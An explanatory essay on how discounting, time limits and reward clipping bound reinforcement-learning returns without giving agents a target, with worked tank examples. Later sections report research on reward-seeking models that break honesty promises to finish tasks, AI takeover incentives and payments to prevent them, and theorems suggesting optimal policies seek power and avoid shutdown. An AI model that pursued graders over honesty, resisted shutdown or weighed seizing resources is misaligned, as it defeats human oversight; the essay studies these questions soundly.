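# How discounting, finite horizons and reward clipping limit learned values without giving an agent a target

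## Rewards, returns and learned values: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each step of training, calculated by a rule that the designer writes, such as one point for every brick knocked out in a video game. Designers rarely let the total reward grow without limit. They discount later rewards, end each run after a while, and clip single rewards that fall outside a fixed range, and the usual combinations of these methods give the total a maximum. This raises the question of whether the agent also has a target, meaning an amount of reward beyond which it would not seek more.

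A ceiling limits how large the sum of rewards can become, but an agent just below it may still gain from every further bit of reward. For the agent to have enough, it would need a satiable objective or a setpoint. A satiable objective has a level beyond which more of the pursued quantity adds nothing. A setpoint is a value such that the objective gets worse on either side of it, like the target temperature on a thermostat. Whether ordinary training supplies either one depends on how rewards turn into learned estimates and learned behavior.

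### States, actions and returns

At each step of training, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in a given state, and learning means changing that rule.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents this way on seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The state was the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels. The reward was the change in the score. The agent chose among 4 to 18 actions, depending on the game, and had no access to the rules or the console's memory.

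A single reward is a poor guide to how good an action was, because the payoff may arrive thousands of steps later. What the agent learns to maximize is therefore the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on:

return = r1 + gamma × r2 + gamma² × r3 + …

Here r1 is the next reward, r2 is the one after it, and gamma is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it comes after r1. If gamma is 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. If gamma is 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 10 give a return of 1 + 0 + 8.1, or 9.1.

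### Value functions and the one-step update

At the moment of choice the return still lies in the future, so the agent needs a forecast of it. The value function is that forecast: the agent's learned estimate of the return it can expect from a state, given the policy it follows. One way to learn it is to wait until the run is over, add up what came in and correct the forecast. Many algorithms do not wait. They exploit the fact that the return from one state equals the next reward plus gamma times the return from the state after it. Putting the current estimate in place of the unknown future return gives the one-step target:

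target = r + gamma × v(next state)

The algorithm moves v(state) part of the way toward this target. If the run ends after this step, there is no next state to value, so the target is r alone. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping.

In this example, an agent moves through a corridor of three states, always in the order A, B, C. Leaving A gives a reward of 1, leaving B gives 0, and leaving C gives 10 and ends the run. The discount factor, gamma, is 0.9. Every value estimate starts at zero, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target.

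| | v(A) | v(B) | v(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After run 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| After run 2 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After run 3 | 1.89 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| In the long run | 9.1 | 9 | 10 |

In the second run, the target for B is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so v(B) goes from 0 to 2.25. The large reward at C begins to affect v(A) only in the third run, once v(B) has risen. Eventually, v(A) settles at 9.1, the return calculated above.

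The algorithm corrects v(A) when it is too high or too low, much as a thermostat corrects temperature, but v(A) is a forecast. The word "target" can mislead here because the update never compares the reward with an amount that would be enough. If the designer raised the reward at C from 10 to 1,000, v(C) would rise to 1,000 and v(A) to 811, and an agent with a choice of corridors would favor this one even more.

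### Episodes, DQN and PPO

An episode is one run from a fresh start to an end. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the open-source library of that name, which gives researchers a common interface for training environments. Two commands run the whole loop. "Reset" begins an episode by putting the environment in an initial state, and "step" carries out one action and returns the new observation and the reward. An episode may end because of the state reached, such as a lost game (termination), or because a time limit stopped a task that could have continued (truncation).

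The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues introduced with their Atari agents, is the first of two learning algorithms that come up often in this field. It learns action values. The value of an action in a given state is the expected return from taking that action now and the best available actions afterward. The one-step target is r plus gamma times the highest action value in the next state, or r alone if the game is over. A neural network receives the screen images and outputs one value per action. The agent takes the action with the highest value, apart from a share of random moves for exploration, so it doesn't need to learn a separate policy. The share of random moves fell from 100% to 10% over the first million frames. With the same network and settings for every game, DQN did better than all earlier methods on six of the seven Atari games tested and better than a human expert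 on three.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value chooses based on the order of its estimates, regardless of how close they are to the maximum possible return. If that maximum is 100 and the agent estimates 97 for one action and 98 for another, it takes the second, just as it would if the estimates were 2 and 3.

The other algorithm is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and uses a value function as a yardstick. The yardstick yields an advantage for each action, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the agent had reason to expect. Over a single step,

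advantage = r + gamma × v(next state) − v(state)

and PPO usually combines such differences over a longer stretch of experience. It makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. Imagine a door in the corridor that leads from A straight to C and also pays 1. An agent used to the long way has v(A) = 9.1, so the advantage of the door is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 9.1 = 0.9, and PPO will steer the policy toward it.

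Once the agent always uses the door, v(A) rises to 10 and the advantage falls to zero. Zero advantage means only that the outcome matches the current forecast, which can change. A second, better door would again have a positive advantage, and PPO would reinforce it in the same way. If the agent had a real setpoint, an outcome above it would call for a downward correction.

PPO's clipping step acts on the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, not on rewards. It removes the gain from pushing that ratio outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2, to prevent destructively large policy changes. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no restraint on policy changes.

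### Why designers limit rewards

Designers discount rewards to keep returns finite. Without discounting, an agent that earned 1 per step forever would have an infinite return, as would one that earned 2, and the learning algorithm could not rank them. A gamma below 1 keeps the returns bounded, as *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) states in giving the standard definition.

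Researchers limit the length of episodes so they can reset the environment. Towers and colleagues note that time for experiments is limited. Pardo and colleagues add that frequent resets expose the agent to more varied situations, even when the task has no natural end.

Researchers clip rewards to keep learning stable. Scores in Atari games differ enormously in scale, so Mnih and colleagues turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative one into −1 during training, and left zeros unchanged. This limited the size of the corrections to the network and let them use one learning rate for all the games. They acknowledged the drawback that the agent could no longer distinguish a large reward from a small one. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) likewise says that clipping keeps the update targets on a reasonable scale but introduces a bias.

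None of these reasons has anything to do with making an agent content.

### Reward, learned value and learned goal

Discussions of what a trained agent "wants" often don't distinguish between the reward the designer writes, the value estimates the network learns, and the goal, if any, the agent pursues. A limit on one need not limit the others. The first practical pitfall listed in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) is confusing reward with value.

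Value estimates can fall outside the range of possible true values. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings for each game. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and set gamma to 0.99, so no true value could be larger than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The estimates often exceeded a million. Most fell back below 100 later in training, and none grew without limit. With the simplest form of the update, 61% of runs went out of range at some point.

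An older example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, which van Hasselt and colleagues reuse, shows how this can happen even when every reward is zero. Suppose a value function has a single adjustable weight w, and assigns w to one state and 2w to the next. The correct answer is w = 0. If training updates only the first state, its target is 0 + gamma × 2w, and the error is (2 × gamma − 1) × w. For any gamma above one half, the error has the same sign as w, so each correction pushes w further from zero. With w at 1 and gamma at 0.99, the target is 1.98. As w rises toward it, the target rises too, because both states share the weight. A table with a separate entry for every state would not have this problem, but a neural network shares weights between states, and a DQN agent picks its actions by the resulting values even if they exceed the highest possible return.

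The link between reward and goal is even weaker. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode, and there was no other reward, so the return could not exceed 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

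Calling this a goal requires a standard for what counts as one. Langosco and colleagues ask whether an agent's behavior is more probable if it is optimizing some reward function or if it is following a fixed routine that optimizes nothing. When the first assumption fits better but the agent earns little of the reward it was trained on, they call the result goal misgeneralization. They concede that several goals may fit the same behavior. For example, the CoinRun agents might have been heading for the tall wall next to the coin, although further tests favored "move right". Within the trained system, the part that estimates values had learned to favor a location, while the part that chooses actions had learned to favor a direction.

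Another of their experiments bears more closely on whether agents learn when they have enough of something. Agents in a maze collected keys, each of which opened one chest, and earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always useful, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so any key beyond the number of chests was worthless. The agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which brought no extra reward and delayed the remaining reward. They had not learned to stop collecting keys once they had enough, because the training reward had never made that relevant.

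These were small networks in arcade games, and more varied training weakened the effect. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels helped a great deal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate work with a similar title, repeated the CoinRun result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. Changing the levels can therefore bring the learned goal closer to the intended one without changing the reward function.

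The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" during training. In its example, reward for picking up trash strengthens whatever routines recognize trash and seek it out, and the resulting agent need not care about the reward signal. The essay also predicts that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward intrinsically and primarily.

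Recent evidence from language models complicates that prediction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) agree that a model can earn high reward without any internal concept of reward. But they note that a model that pursues the grader's verdict behaves identically to one that pursues the intended aim as long as the two coincide. To distinguish them, they took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. One test forced a choice between keeping a promise of honesty and finishing a task. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finishing, and 9% after training on those in which it rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures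 were 40% and 24%.

That is good evidence that beliefs about reward can come to influence a model's behavior, and that more training can strengthen this effect. It does not refute the essay, because the measure cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim.

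## Bounded return, satiable goals and setpoints

The shape of an agent's objective determines whether the agent can ever have enough. This holds for the reward a designer writes and for any goal the agent learns in training, so the same definitions apply to both.

### The definitions

Let x be the amount of whatever the agent pursues, and let f(x) be its reward for a step that leaves it with x.

- The return is bounded if there is some number B such that no policy has an expected return above B.
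- The objective is satiable if f(x) rises until x reaches some level s, short of the largest possible x, and never gets higher than f(s) after that.
- The objective has a setpoint at s if f(x) rises until x reaches s and falls from there on.

Any objective with a setpoint is also satiable, because going beyond s adds nothing. A satiable objective need not have a setpoint, since f(x) may stay level above s. Economists call a setpoint in consumption a "bliss point", the amount past which more would leave a consumer less satisfied. A bound on the return does not determine how each reward depends on x.

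### Three rewards for a water tank

An agent controls a tank that holds up to 100 liters. At each step it can add or release any amount of water, and its reward depends on the resulting level x. The table shows three rewards that a designer might choose, where abs(x − 60) is the distance between x and 60.

| Reward | Formula | x = 30 | x = 60 | x = 80 | x = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | x/100 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
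| Plateau | min(x, 60)/60 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Peak | 1 − abs(x − 60)/60 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

All three rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with gamma at 0.99 the largest possible return is 100, as it was for the Atari agents with clipped rewards. The agent can reach this return under each formula.

Suppose the tank contains 80 liters. With the rising reward, staying at that level forever yields a return of 80 and filling the tank yields 100, so the agent fills it. With the plateau reward, both yield 100, and the agent is indifferent among all levels from 60 up. With the peak reward, staying yields 67, so the agent lets out 20 liters and gets 100. The return has the same ceiling in all three cases, but only the peak reward gives the agent a reason to let water out.

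The rising agent stops at 100 liters only because the tank is full. With a 200-liter tank, the same formula would give a reward of 2 per step at the top, the ceiling on return would rise to 200, and the agent would fill that tank too. The plateau and peak agents would gain nothing from the extra room.

A setpoint can also exist without a limit on the return. With the reward −(x − 60)² in a tank of unlimited size, the setpoint is 60 liters, where the reward is 0, and no return can be higher than that. But the return has no lower limit, since the reward keeps falling as the excess grows, to −10,000 per step at 100 liters over the setpoint and −1,000,000 at 1,000 liters over. The return can lack an upper limit too. Without discounting, an agent with the peak reward that stays at 60 liters for N steps gets a return of N, which grows without limit as the run gets longer. This agent still has a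 setpoint, and at 80 liters it would let water out.

Conversely, an objective can have a bounded return without being satiable. In an unlimited tank holding x liters, the reward 1 − e^(−x/60) approaches 1 but never reaches it. With gamma at 0.99, the return stays below 100, but each additional liter still increases it slightly.

Flattening a reward does not by itself produce a target. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses agents that gather resources and should take no more than they need, because others need those resources too. An agent with several objectives can shift its effort to another one when the first reaches a suitable level. An agent with a single objective has no such alternative, and it would keep maximizing its utility even if that utility rose more slowly. The paper suggests using a utility that falls once the agent has gathered a satisfactory amount.

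A plateau lies between those two designs. It removes the gain from excess without penalizing it, so tiny influences determine what the agent does. A bonus of a millionth of a point per liter would make the agent fill the tank, and a penalty of the same size would make it stop at 60.

Even an agent whose reward peaks at a particular water level has a target only for the water. It still maximizes total reward, so if it found a second tank that gave reward in the same way, it would control the water level in both. Giving the agent a target for its total return would be a separate design choice.

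### Why the size of the ceiling doesn't matter

If the designer multiplies every reward by 1,000, every return and expected return also becomes 1,000 times larger, because a return is a weighted sum of rewards. If one policy's expected return was 2 higher than another's, it is now 2,000 higher. The policies stay in the same order, so the best policy does not change.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) gives this proof in a few lines, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists multiplication by a positive constant as a change that preserves the set of optimal policies. Multiplying the tank's reward by 1,000 raises the ceiling on return from 100 to 100,000, and dividing it by 1,000 lowers the ceiling to 0.1. In both cases, the rising agent still fills the tank and the peak agent still drains it to 60. We therefore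 can't tell whether an agent has a target just from knowing that its return cannot exceed 100.

Adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy in a task that never ends. For example, subtracting 1 from the reward 1 − abs(x − 60)/60 gives −abs(x − 60)/60, which has a maximum of zero and the same setpoint, x = 60. If the agent can end the run, the constant can change the best policy, because a positive constant favors longer runs and a negative one shorter runs.

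Reward scale does matter for agents that choose partly at random. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy that takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × advantage), where β is a fixed positive number. If β is 1 and one of two actions has an advantage 0.1 higher than the other, the agent picks the better action 52% of the time. Multiplying all rewards by 100 increases the gap to 10, and the agent then picks the better action more than 99.99% of the time. Larger rewards make this agent more consistent but don't change the water level it favors.

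### Insurance against not having enough

So far the agent has known exactly how much water it has. Now suppose the tank may leak after the agent sets the level, and the reward depends on what is left. The tank loses nothing with probability 0.9, 10 liters with probability 0.09, 20 liters with probability 0.009, 30 liters with probability 0.0009 and 40 liters with probability 0.0001. The agent can reset the level at every step.

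| Level set by the agent | Chance that 60 liters remain | Expected plateau reward | Expected peak reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.9 | 0.9815 | 0.9815 |
| 70 | 0.99 | 0.9982 | 0.8482 |
| 80 | 0.999 | 0.9998 | 0.6848 |
| 90 | 0.9999 | 0.99998 | 0.5185 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.3519 |

The plateau agent now fills the tank to the top. Going from 70 to 80 liters raises its chance of having enough from 0.99 to 0.999 and adds less than 0.002 to its expected reward, but the extra water carries no penalty, so the agent adds it. Its behavior looks just like the rising agent's. A noisy gauge has the same effect. If the reading may be off by 5 liters either way, the plateau agent keeps pouring until the gauge shows at least 65.

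*Soft optimizer*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, gives the general form of this argument. It describes an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the AI still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car above one with a 0.999 chance. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it slightly more likely that at least one is pink, that is the best plan.

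A setpoint prevents this kind of hoarding. The peak agent stays at 60 liters, because nine times out of ten there is no leak and an extra liter would put it above the setpoint. The agent with the squared penalty aims for an average of 60 liters after leaks. The leaks take 1.1 liters on average, so it sets the level to 61.1.

However, a setpoint does not remove the value of other kinds of insurance. The peak agent expects a return of about 98.1 with the leaks and would get 100 with a sealed tank, so sealing the tank is worth almost 1.9 to it. A better gauge or a guard at the valve could be worth something too. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this to a superintelligence that cares only about painting one particular car red. It explains that the superintelligence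 could still spend energy making extra sure the car was red and building defenses to keep anyone from painting it blue.

How much insurance an agent builds up depends on how much reward it loses by doing so. If each liter in the tank reduced reward by 0.0001 per step, the plateau agent would stop at 80 liters, because the penalty for another liter would exceed its benefit. A general dislike of effort would have a similar effect, but it may not be a reliable safety measure. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of the supplement, argues that a lazy person who saw a reasonable chance of creating a hardworking servant might well do so.

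Accepting any plan that is good enough has a related weakness. If the agent accepts any plan with an expected reward above 0.95, it may set the level to 60, but under the plateau reward it may also fill the tank. *soft optimizer* adds that such an agent might also accept replacing itself with a maximizer. This last objection applies to agents that can build or alter other agents, not to a network that can only open and close a valve.

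### Small chances of huge payoffs

A ceiling on returns affects which gambles an agent takes. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100. A bet that succeeds with probability p and otherwise yields nothing is then worth at most 100 × p. An agent with a guaranteed return of 1 will turn down every bet with less than a 1% chance of success, whatever the prize. Without a ceiling, a one-in-a-million chance of 2 million would be worth 2, and the agent would take it.

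Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 does not change the 1% threshold, because the threshold depends on the share of the maximum return that the agent already has for certain. With a safe return of 98 out of 100, the agent would refuse any bet with less than a 98% chance of success.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates what can happen when value has no upper bound. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. Someone who values years without limit and maximizes expected value accepts all 50,000 offers, and is left with less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

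An upper limit on value stops the sequence, because eventually ten times as many years adds so little value that even a 0.1% loss of probability outweighs it. But an agent with such a limit will sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. Recklessness is their term for being willing to give up any sure thing for a long shot with a large enough payoff. They show that a theory can avoid both only by denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They also argue that even timid theories tend to recommend certain long shots.

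Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) treats timidity as an advantage. It proposes training AIs to have roughly the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This gives $100 a utility of 0.63, $394 a utility of 0.9806, and the whole universe a utility just under 1. Suppose an AI believes it has a 50% chance of seizing the universe if it tries, and a 51% chance that humans will pay it $394 if it cooperates. Cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 × 0.9806, or 0.5001, and trying to seize the universe has one just under 0.5, so the AI cooperates. An AI that valued every dollar equally would have to be offered more than half the universe to cooperate.

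This AI is not satiable, since it would always prefer another dollar. It also does not necessarily slow down as it gets richer. Forethought points out that differences in utility describe which gambles an agent prefers, not how hard it will work for its next dollar.

The protection depends on the odds, since an AI that was 99.9% sure of a successful takeover and only 99% sure of being paid would refuse any payment, however large. The training would also have to carry over from small gambles to a real chance of taking over the world. Forethought reports that in its first experiments with language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes generalized substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. That is encouraging, but an AI may choose differently in a described gamble than it would if it could actually seize power.

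### One insatiable preference among many

Another argument for setpoints in AI goals, besides avoiding bad bets, is that they weaken the incentive for extreme actions. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) cites Pihlakas and Pyykkö for the idea that bounded, homeostatic objectives are safer to optimize for this reason. Homeostasis is how a living body keeps quantities such as its temperature within a healthy range. An agent built on this principle would have many goals, each with its own setpoint. It would gain little from pushing any of them to an extreme, and it could rest once all were near their setpoints.

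Squared penalties also make such an agent balance its goals. If each of two tanks has a penalty of (x − 60)², being 10 liters off in both gives a total penalty of 200, while being 20 liters off in only one gives 400. The agent will therefore adjust the tank further from its setpoint before perfecting the other.

The squared penalty has its own weakness because it can grow without limit. In an unlimited tank, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a 1,000-liter excess has an expected penalty of 100, the same as being 10 liters off for certain. The larger the possible excess, the larger the certain error the agent would accept to avoid the same small risk. Beckstead and Thomas use the term negative recklessness for accepting a serious harm for certain to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater one. Under expected value theory, avoiding this requires a lower limit on value, so a homeostatic goal needs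 that limit as well as a setpoint to keep the stakes low.

An upper limit on total reward does not prevent gaming by itself, either. Metoyer rewarded agents for reducing their needs, and an agent's total reward could never exceed the needs it started with. PPO agents still mostly failed their task when they also had an easy action that reset those needs.

A broader objection is that a single insatiable goal is enough to make an AI want all the resources it can get, even if its many other goals are satiable. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares a diver's need for oxygen with the wish to make the world better. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but stops worrying once there is enough air and does not stockpile canisters. The wish to improve the world has no such stopping point, so someone with both preferences is insatiable overall.

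If the peak agent also receives 0.001 points for each liter in a reservoir of unlimited size, it still keeps 60 liters in the tank, because each liter missing there lowers its reward by 1/60 of a point, or about 0.017. But it never has a reason to stop filling the reservoir, so the setpoint keeps the tank at 60 liters without limiting how much water the agent tries to collect.

The supplement argues that this would be bad for people even if the AI were not hostile to them. Humans endanger chimpanzees because they want land and wood, even though many also care about chimpanzees. To leave humanity alone, a powerful AI would have to give up some resources, though not many. An AI whose goals could be fully satisfied might still need the resources of a whole galaxy to satisfy them.

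The objection is sound for additive goals, but an insatiable preference can still be bounded, like the preference for money in Forethought's proposal. An AI with such a preference would take more whenever it safely could, but would not risk much to get it. The objection therefore applies most strongly to an AI so powerful that it could take everything with almost no risk, which is the kind of AI the supplement discusses.

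Its authors also call the point about adding preferences a simplification. Their underlying reason is that "push on reality in the following direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing a little, but not too much, and never building anything that pushes harder. They expect training for restraint to produce only a superficial change that would not last as an AI became more capable. They base this prediction on what they regard as a recurring lesson of past research, and the tank example can neither support nor refute it.

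Developers may be able to make use of satiable preferences in AIs that are not yet so powerful. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares these preferences to hunger. Almost anyone will lie or steal if that is the only way to eat, so stable societies make sure that people can get food honestly. Similarly, if an AI mainly wants a high score, its developers could guarantee it one for as long as they do not catch it undermining their control. The AI would then have little to gain from a takeover.

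Redwood Research recognizes that this could backfire if an AI has mixed goals. Suppose 90% of its motivation took few resources to satisfy and 10% was a misaligned ambition. Once the 90% was satisfied, the ambition would drive most of the AI's behavior, although the AI would still risk losing a guaranteed reward if its developers caught it acting on that ambition.

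## Discounting: a ceiling on value and a preference for sooner

With a discount factor below 1, an agent's return is bounded even if it runs forever and collects reward at every step. To see why, suppose that no single reward, positive or negative, is larger in size than Rmax. The return is then at most what the agent would get from Rmax at every step, which is Rmax × S, where

S = 1 + gamma + gamma² + gamma³ + …

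Multiplying S by gamma gives the same series without its first term, so gamma × S = S − 1, and S = 1/(1 − gamma). A value is an expected return, so the same limit applies to it:

abs(V) ≤ Rmax/(1 − gamma)

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives this bound for rewards between 0 and 1. It calls 1/(1 − gamma) the effective horizon because this quantity is proportional to the half-life, the number of steps after which a reward counts for half as much.

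| gamma | Ceiling on value if Rmax = 1 | Half-life in steps | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 0.90 |

Researchers have trained Atari agents with each of the last two settings. Going from one to the other raises the ceiling tenfold, although the game and its rewards stay the same.

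Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. At a gamma of 0.99, the first 100 rewards account for only 63% of the largest possible return. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound on the remaining rewards to decide how long a practice run must be for later rewards to be negligible. Rewards after the first n can add at most Rmax × gamma^n/(1 − gamma). With gamma at 0.99 and Rmax at 1, this bound falls below 1% of the largest possible return after 459 steps.

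### Discounting as a chance of ending

Discounting has the same effect on expected returns as a constant risk that the run will end. Suppose every reward counts in full, but after each step the run ends with probability 1 − gamma. The agent receives r1 for certain, r2 with probability gamma and r3 with probability gamma², so its expected total equals the discounted return. With gamma at 0.99, the run has a 1% chance of ending after each step and lasts 100 steps on average. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) therefore treats discounting as a special case of a finite run, and notes that people often mistake it for an infinite run.

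Like a worker who could be laid off any day, an agent that discounts has a reason to want reward early but no reason to turn any down.

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that the comparison is limited because the probability 1 − gamma is the same in every state and after every action, while real endings often depend on what the agent does, such as whether it stays away from a cliff. A discounting agent still has a reason to avoid such endings. If it earns 1 per step with gamma at 0.99, it would lose future rewards with a discounted value of 100 by falling off the cliff or being switched off, so it is not indifferent to either.

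### Build or collect

Discounting can change which rewards an agent pursues. Suppose an agent can collect 1 per step from now on, or spend 20 steps building a machine, earning nothing, and then collect 2 per step forever. The two plans have these values:

collect = 1/(1 − gamma)

build = 2 × gamma²⁰/(1 − gamma)

Building is better if 2 × gamma²⁰ is greater than 1, so gamma must exceed about 0.966. At that threshold the half-life is 20 steps, so the wait halves the value of the later income and cancels the machine's doubling of it. With gamma at 0.99, collecting is worth 100 and building about 164, so the agent builds. With gamma at 0.95, collecting is worth 20 and building about 14, so the agent collects.

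Neither agent stops collecting reward. The impatient one accepts less reward per step, but it would choose 1.1 per step over 1 if both were available immediately. It would also build the machine if the machine yielded 3 per step, since building would then be worth 21.5.

An extra reward of c that arrives n steps after the next one raises the return by gamma^n × c, which is positive for any gamma above zero, however much reward the agent already has. The increase may be too small to matter in practice. With gamma at 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away adds about 0.00004, which errors in the value estimates could easily hide. The agent may then ignore that reward because of the delay, though it would still take the same reward now.

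Together, discounting and a maximum reward limit how long an agent will give up reward now to earn more later. Suppose it can collect 1 per step now, or collect nothing while it builds something that pays at most 2 per step. It will not build for longer than one half-life, the time it takes discounting to halve a reward's value. That is 68 whole steps at a discount factor of 0.99 and 692 at 0.999. This rules out longer projects, but the agent still maximizes reward over the steps that carry significant weight.

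*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes an experiment with a similar choice. A planning agent could take a reward of 4 at every step or give up immediate rewards for a much larger one later. With gamma at 0.4 or below, it always took the immediate reward and finished with 792. At 0.6 or above, it waited for the larger rewards and earned 33,000. At 0.5, where the two plans had nearly equal discounted values, it sometimes switched between them. The short-sighted agent earned only about a fortieth as much as the patient one, but it kept collecting reward at every step.

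### Haste that looks like contentment

Some tasks give only one reward, at the end. If the agent earns 10 for reaching a goal on step n, its return is 10 × gamma^(n − 1). With gamma at 0.99, arriving on step 11 gives a return of 9.04 and arriving on step 101 gives 3.66. The return can never exceed 10, so the agent can improve it only by arriving sooner or more reliably.

*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) explains this haste using the random-ending interpretation. An agent that maximizes discounted reward is maximizing its chance of reaching the target before it fails or a random time limit expires. It may therefore accept danger to save time. Suppose a shortcut saves ten steps but has a 5% chance of failure, so it keeps 95% of the reward's value. With a gamma of 0.99, the ten extra steps on the safe route keep only 90.4%, so the agent takes the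 shortcut. With a gamma of 0.999, they keep 99.0%, so it takes the safe route.

When the agent hurries to the goal, collects its reward and stops, it stops because the episode is over. An observer could mistake this for contentment, and a time limit can create the same impression. Testing whether the agent has had enough would require letting the run continue and offering another reward, which an agent that maximizes discounted return would also pursue.

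When a reward measures progress toward a setpoint, discounting also makes the return depend on the path the agent takes.

### What theorems on power-seeking say about gamma

The discount factor also affects which options are worth keeping open. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure an agent's power in a given state by averaging the best return it could get under each of many possible reward functions. They leave out the current state's reward and rescale the average so that a longer horizon doesn't inflate it.

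The environments in the power-seeking theorems have finitely many states, so every reward function has a largest reward and every discounted return has a ceiling. The incentive to seek power in these theorems therefore does not depend on unlimited reward.

Turner's blog post about the work, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, describes an agent that can eat candy or wait. If it waits, it can then choose between chocolate and a hug. Candy, chocolate and the hug are final states, so the agent stays in the one it chooses and receives the same reward at every later step. Each state, including waiting, has a random reward between 0 and 1.

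If gamma is close to 0, only the next state matters, and waiting is better than candy for half of the reward functions. If gamma is close to 1, nearly all the return comes from the final state. Two of the three final states are reachable only by waiting, so waiting is optimal for two-thirds of the reward functions. The agent's power at the start rises from 2/3, the expected highest of two random rewards, to 3/4, the expected highest of three.

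The post also gives the example of two roommates. The one who chooses today's ice cream shop has more short-term power, while the one who decides where they will live next year has more long-term power.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves results for gamma at 0 and at 1. When gamma is 0, the action that seeks the most power leads to the state with the most possible next states, provided that each action has a certain outcome and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. When gamma is 1, no action increases the agent's power in expectation, so staying put, where possible, preserves as much power as any other action. A far-sighted agent still usually gives up some options to reach a good outcome, much as people spend money they have saved.

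The theorems that hold for every gamma require one set of options to contain a copy of another, a condition that Turner and colleagues describe as hard to satisfy. Their theorems that apply more widely assume that the agent maximizes average reward, which they treat as the case where gamma is 1. One of these theorems implies that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies with gamma near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

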